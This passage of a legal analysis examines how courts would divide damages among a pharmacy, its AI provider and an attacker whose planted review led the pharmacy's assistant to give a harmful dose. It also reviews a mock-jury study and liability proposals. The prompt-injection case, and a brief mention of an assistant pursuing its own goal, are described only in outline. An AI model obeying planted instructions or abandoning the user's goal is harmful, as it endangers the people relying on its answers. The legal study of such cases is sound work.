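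Many legislatures have compromised by making only defendants with a large share of the fault liable for the whole award. If the threshold is 51%, the pharmacy's 30% falls below it, so the shopper still collects $500,000. If the jury instead put 50% on the pharmacy, 20% on the provider and 30% on the attacker, she would collect $700,000. Moving one point from the attacker to the pharmacy would bring the pharmacy to the threshold, and she would collect the full $1,000,000.

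Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite, a Pennsylvania jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares because an employer answers for its employees, and the total of 64% made the employer liable for the whole loss. The shopper could likewise add the share of a pharmacy employee who carelessly connected the reviews to the assistant to the pharmacy's own share, but not the provider's share, because the provider is a separate company.

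California divides the award by type of loss. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $400,000 of the shopper's award is for financial losses, she collects all of it plus 50% of the remaining $600,000, or $700,000 in total. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court let a careless bar owner benefit from this rule even though the customer's attacker had acted deliberately.

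Connecticut and Oregon start with several liability but redistribute a share that the claimant cannot collect. If the court splits the attacker's 50% in proportion to the companies' fault, the pharmacy owes $600,000 and the provider $400,000. Oregon exempts a defendant with 25% of the fault or less from this redistribution, so the provider would owe none of the attacker's share.

English and German law generally make each wrongdoer liable to the victim for the whole of an injury they caused together. The EU's new product liability directive does the same for companies liable under it, and does not let them reduce their liability because the attacker contributed to the harm. In those countries, the shopper can recover in full by winning against one solvent defendant.

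### Contribution between the companies

A defendant who has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from the other wrongdoers. This claim is called contribution. If the shopper collects $1,000,000 from the pharmacy, the provider plainly owes the pharmacy $200,000, but the two companies will argue about who bears the attacker's $500,000 share.

In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court divided an insolvent wrongdoer's share according to fault rather than equally, so two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the loss. By that method, the pharmacy would end up paying $600,000 and the provider $400,000, unless an indemnity in their contract required a different split.

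Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an intentional wrongdoer can seek contribution from careless ones, so even the attacker might have a claim. If he inherited money and paid the shopper her $1,000,000, he could demand $300,000 from the pharmacy and $200,000 from the provider for failing to stop him. Bublick finds this hard to justify, and it is hard to disagree. Nevada bars such claims, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *An Answer to the Intentional Tortfeasor Question* (2015).

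### When the attacker meant to cause harm

Jurors are likely to put most of the fault on someone who hurt a stranger on purpose. Harris (2020) points out in *The Allocation of Fault Between Intentional and Negligent Tortfeasors* that this produces a strange result under several liability. A careless business has to pay less for failing to stop an attacker if the attacker is more vicious.

*Brandon v. County of Richardson* (2001) shows how much assigning part of the loss to intentional wrongdoers can reduce what a negligent party owes. Two men raped Teena Brandon in Nebraska. She reported them to the sheriff, who made no effort to arrest them or protect her, and within a week they murdered her. The trial judge found the county negligent but assigned the murderers 85% of the $80,000 awarded for non-economic losses. The judge also awarded a small sum for economic losses and deducted 1% for Brandon's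 supposed negligence, which left the county owing $17,360.97. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the division because state law did not permit comparing negligent and intentional wrongdoers. It also overturned the 1% deduction.

Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third)* on apportionment, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort owes the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If the pharmacy was careless because it left its assistant open to malicious reviews, it owes its own $300,000 plus the attacker's $500,000, and the provider owes the remaining $200,000.

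The pharmacy would probably argue that its duty was to prevent wrong answers in general, and that section 14 covers only precautions against deliberate harm. That argument is weak if the shopper's case rests on the unchecked reviews, since the main reason to check them is that somebody might plant something. Section 14 could also apply to the provider if its fault was failing to make the model resist planted instructions. The provider would then owe up to $700,000. The shopper could still collect only $1,000,000 in total, but she would be more likely to get it if one company ran out of money.

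#### Which states differ

Section 14 becomes law in a state only if a court or legislature adopts it. Indiana's Supreme Court declined to do so in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, a case about a murdered motel guest. Justice Rucker (2013) noted that Indiana's statute defines fault to include intentional acts and requires jurors to consider everyone who contributed to the harm. Indiana also gives defendants no right of contribution, and he thought it incongruous to make the motel owner pay the murderer's share without letting the owner recover it from the murderer. The lack of contribution would matter little to the pharmacy, because a claim against a penniless attacker is worthless.

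An Indiana jury can still put more fault on the business than on the criminal. Rucker cites an earlier ruling that upheld such a verdict because the crime might never have happened if the business had kept the attacker out. The shopper's lawyer would argue the same about the reviews.

Rucker lists Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota as states that also compare intentional and negligent fault and impose only several liability. Utah began allowing the comparison in 2015. In *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court read its state's statute the same way, over three dissents. In these states, the shopper would ordinarily collect $500,000.

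Rucker cites contrary rulings from Kansas, Florida and Tennessee that a careless defendant cannot reduce its liability by blaming a criminal it should have guarded against. If a court leaves the attacker out of the comparison, the companies' shares of 30% and 20% become 60% and 40%. The shopper then collects the full $1,000,000, even under several liability.

| Rule | Most the pharmacy owes | Most the provider owes | The shopper collects |
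|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 51% threshold | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| California, with $400,000 of financial loss | $580,000 | $520,000 | $700,000 |
| Attacker left out of the comparison | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Section 14, applied to the pharmacy | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

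A lawyer would have to check the current position in each state. By Bublick's count in 2003, most states refused the comparison, but the minority allowing it was growing, and courts in nearly half the states had recently faced the question. Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed the comparison in 1998, but the legislature overruled the decision within about a year.

The pharmacy would say it is unfair to make it pay for a crime it did not commit. Harris answers that refusing to compare the two kinds of fault only makes the careless business, rather than the innocent victim, bear the risk that the attacker cannot pay. The business could have avoided that risk by taking reasonable care, or insured against it. The insurance argument has become less convincing for chatbots now that some liability policies exclude generative AI.

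### If the attacker was a prankster

If a teenager planted the dose as a joke and never expected anyone to take it, he was probably only careless. Section 14 then does not apply, because he committed no intentional tort. Even states that refuse to compare deliberate wrongdoing with carelessness would count his share. Under several liability, the shopper collects $500,000 instead of the $1,000,000 she might have received if he had meant to hurt her.

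The shopper will therefore want to prove that the attacker was malicious, while the pharmacy will want to prove that he was joking. If nobody has identified him, the jury may have to decide his motive from the text of the review alone. If he committed deceit without expecting an injury, the shopper could argue that this was still an intentional tort, but it is unclear whether courts would apply section 14 to it.

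The shopper may lose less than it first appears if the attacker was merely careless. Jurors might assign less blame to an attacker who meant it as a joke. If they gave him 30%, the pharmacy 42% and the provider 28%, the shopper would collect $700,000 from the two companies. His family's home insurance might also pay if he was only careless. With the original shares and a $300,000 policy, she would collect $800,000 in total.

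Her lawyer's best strategy therefore depends on the state. In Indiana, she collects $800,000 if the teenager was careless and insured, but only $500,000 if he was malicious. In a state that follows section 14, she could collect the full award by proving malice.

### The mock-jury experiment

These calculations take the jury's percentages as given. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how people assign such percentages when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of a business's data.

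In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear any fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator updated the amounts as they typed.

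#### Where the AI's share went

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did so in almost 40% of responses about the manuscript and the deleted data, where the deploying company had helped to cause the harm, compared with about 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where the company had not. Participants who saw AI systems as more humanlike were hardly more likely to blame them.

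Three people who judged the manuscript case started from the same division and then took the AI's share out in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased all the remaining shares proportionally. The third assigned the company less fault than before, even though its AI was no longer included in the comparison, and shifted the difference to the victim and the user. In a $1,000,000 case under comparative fault, the extra 15 percentage points of fault would cost the victim $150,000.

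Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that part of the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If everyone's share should instead rise in proportion, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 responses (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people treat the company leniently, because the higher one also counts people who kept the relative shares the same.

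The participants were fairly consistent about who deserved more blame. When they thought one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time. But when they thought two parties were equal in this respect, they gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

#### The effect of knowing the consequences

Telling participants the legal consequences had little effect. The researchers expected some participants to adjust their percentages to help the victim, for example by raising a company's share to 51% so that it would owe the whole award. They tested contributory negligence, joint and several liability, and a threshold version of each. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the rate of findings on the victim's side of the cutoff by 3.9 percentage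 points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.6.

Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the relevant threshold after participants had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not. Those who explained their answers did not mention the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% because they assumed it had promised to keep the data safe, although nothing in the case suggested this. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated an earlier explanation almost word for word.

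Real juries may respond more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar the claim. Other differences between the states might explain this result.

#### What it can show about a manipulated assistant

All four cases involved unintentional harm and none involved a jailbreak, so participants never had to weigh a company's carelessness against an attacker's malice. The experiment treated the model provider and the deployer as one company because the researchers expected the two to settle their shares mostly by contract. Participants heard no witnesses and did not debate with other jurors. In some of the cases, few participants started close enough to the threshold for a small change to matter, which made an effect harder to detect.

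The user and the victim were also different people, whereas the shopper in variant B is both. A juror who first blamed the pharmacy's assistant might later shift some of that blame to the shopper for trusting it, or to the attacker. Under several liability, she would lose money either way.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses how loss is divided between developer and deployer, though only for discrimination. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, insurance and health care. Its rules on fault take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Non-discrimination requirement in Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*.

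If someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws over such a decision, the court will divide liability by each company's relative fault. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. The law creates no new joint and several liability, and it voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's discriminatory acts. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that deployers remain liable for uses the developer did not intend.

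Suppose planted text causes a lender's AI system to reject loan applicants with foreign-sounding names. If the developer sold the system for assessing loans, the court compares the two companies' fault. But the lender cannot pass any of the liability to a developer that sold the system only to answer questions about branch opening hours.

The rule would not help the injured shopper, whose claim has nothing to do with discrimination. The pharmacy's assistant is probably outside the law anyway, because the statute excludes chatbots that give information or answer questions, provided that nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and a use policy forbids it. Still, if a legislature extended the ban on indemnities to injury claims, the change would be significant, because the pharmacy would no longer have to pay for its provider's carelessness.

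### Proposals for dividing the fault

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to several liability. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single unintentional harm, each would be jointly and severally liable. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The exception would protect a victim if jurors moved the AI's share to a user who cannot pay, but not if they moved it to the victim. The researchers accept that the exception could burden smaller companies.

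Their proposal would work in the opposite way to section 14 because it covers only unintentional acts. It could help the shopper if the attacker was a careless prankster, but not if he meant to injure someone. A state that wanted to protect her in both cases would need both rules. The proposal also applies to users as well as companies, a drawback its authors do not discuss. A parent who carelessly passed on a chatbot's answer to a neighbour could owe the whole award if the company behind the chatbot went bankrupt.

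*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes how to assign liability for adversarial attacks, distinguishing systems that a company installs once from those it keeps updating. Under its proposal, if someone fools a car park's camera with a fake licence plate, only the car park's operator would be responsible. For a chatbot built on a language model, the developer and the deployer would be jointly liable for limiting the risk of attacks, because the deployer often lacks the technical ability to fix the model and joint liability would encourage the two to cooperate. The paper also proposes stopping developers from using contracts to pass the duty to correct unlawful output down to deployers.

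This would let the shopper collect her full award from either company, whatever the attacker's motive. But the distinction between one-off and continuous deployment does not fit prompt injection well. The planted review works because the assistant reads it while answering, so it would work just as well on a model that nobody had updated for a year. A better test would be whether the system reads text from strangers. The proposal also leaves open how the two companies should divide the loss between themselves.

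Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts assign fault using logs of what the user and the AI system did. The court would identify the step that caused the harm and ask whether it served the user's goal, whether the user's permissions covered it, and whether the system failed to request a needed confirmation. If an assistant abandoned the user's goal for one of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. If a professional relied on an answer despite clear warnings that it was unverified, the professional would bear much of the fault.

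Logs would help in variant B. They might show that the provider's model flagged the review as suspicious and the pharmacy's software ignored the flag, which would justify assigning the pharmacy a larger share of the loss. But Yao's categories concern a user, a system and the companies behind it, and none of the paper's four cases depends on an outsider who planted instructions. The shopper wanted safe advice, and the assistant departed from that goal because of someone else's text. It is unclear whether Yao would treat this as the system's own departure, and Yao's method would not produce percentages either way.

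Yao also acknowledges that the company most likely to be sued usually controls the logs. Yao suggests that courts could draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete, or require it to prove that it was not at fault. Even perfect logs would not make the attacker's $500,000 recoverable, and Yao looks to strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for losses that no solvent defendant has to cover.
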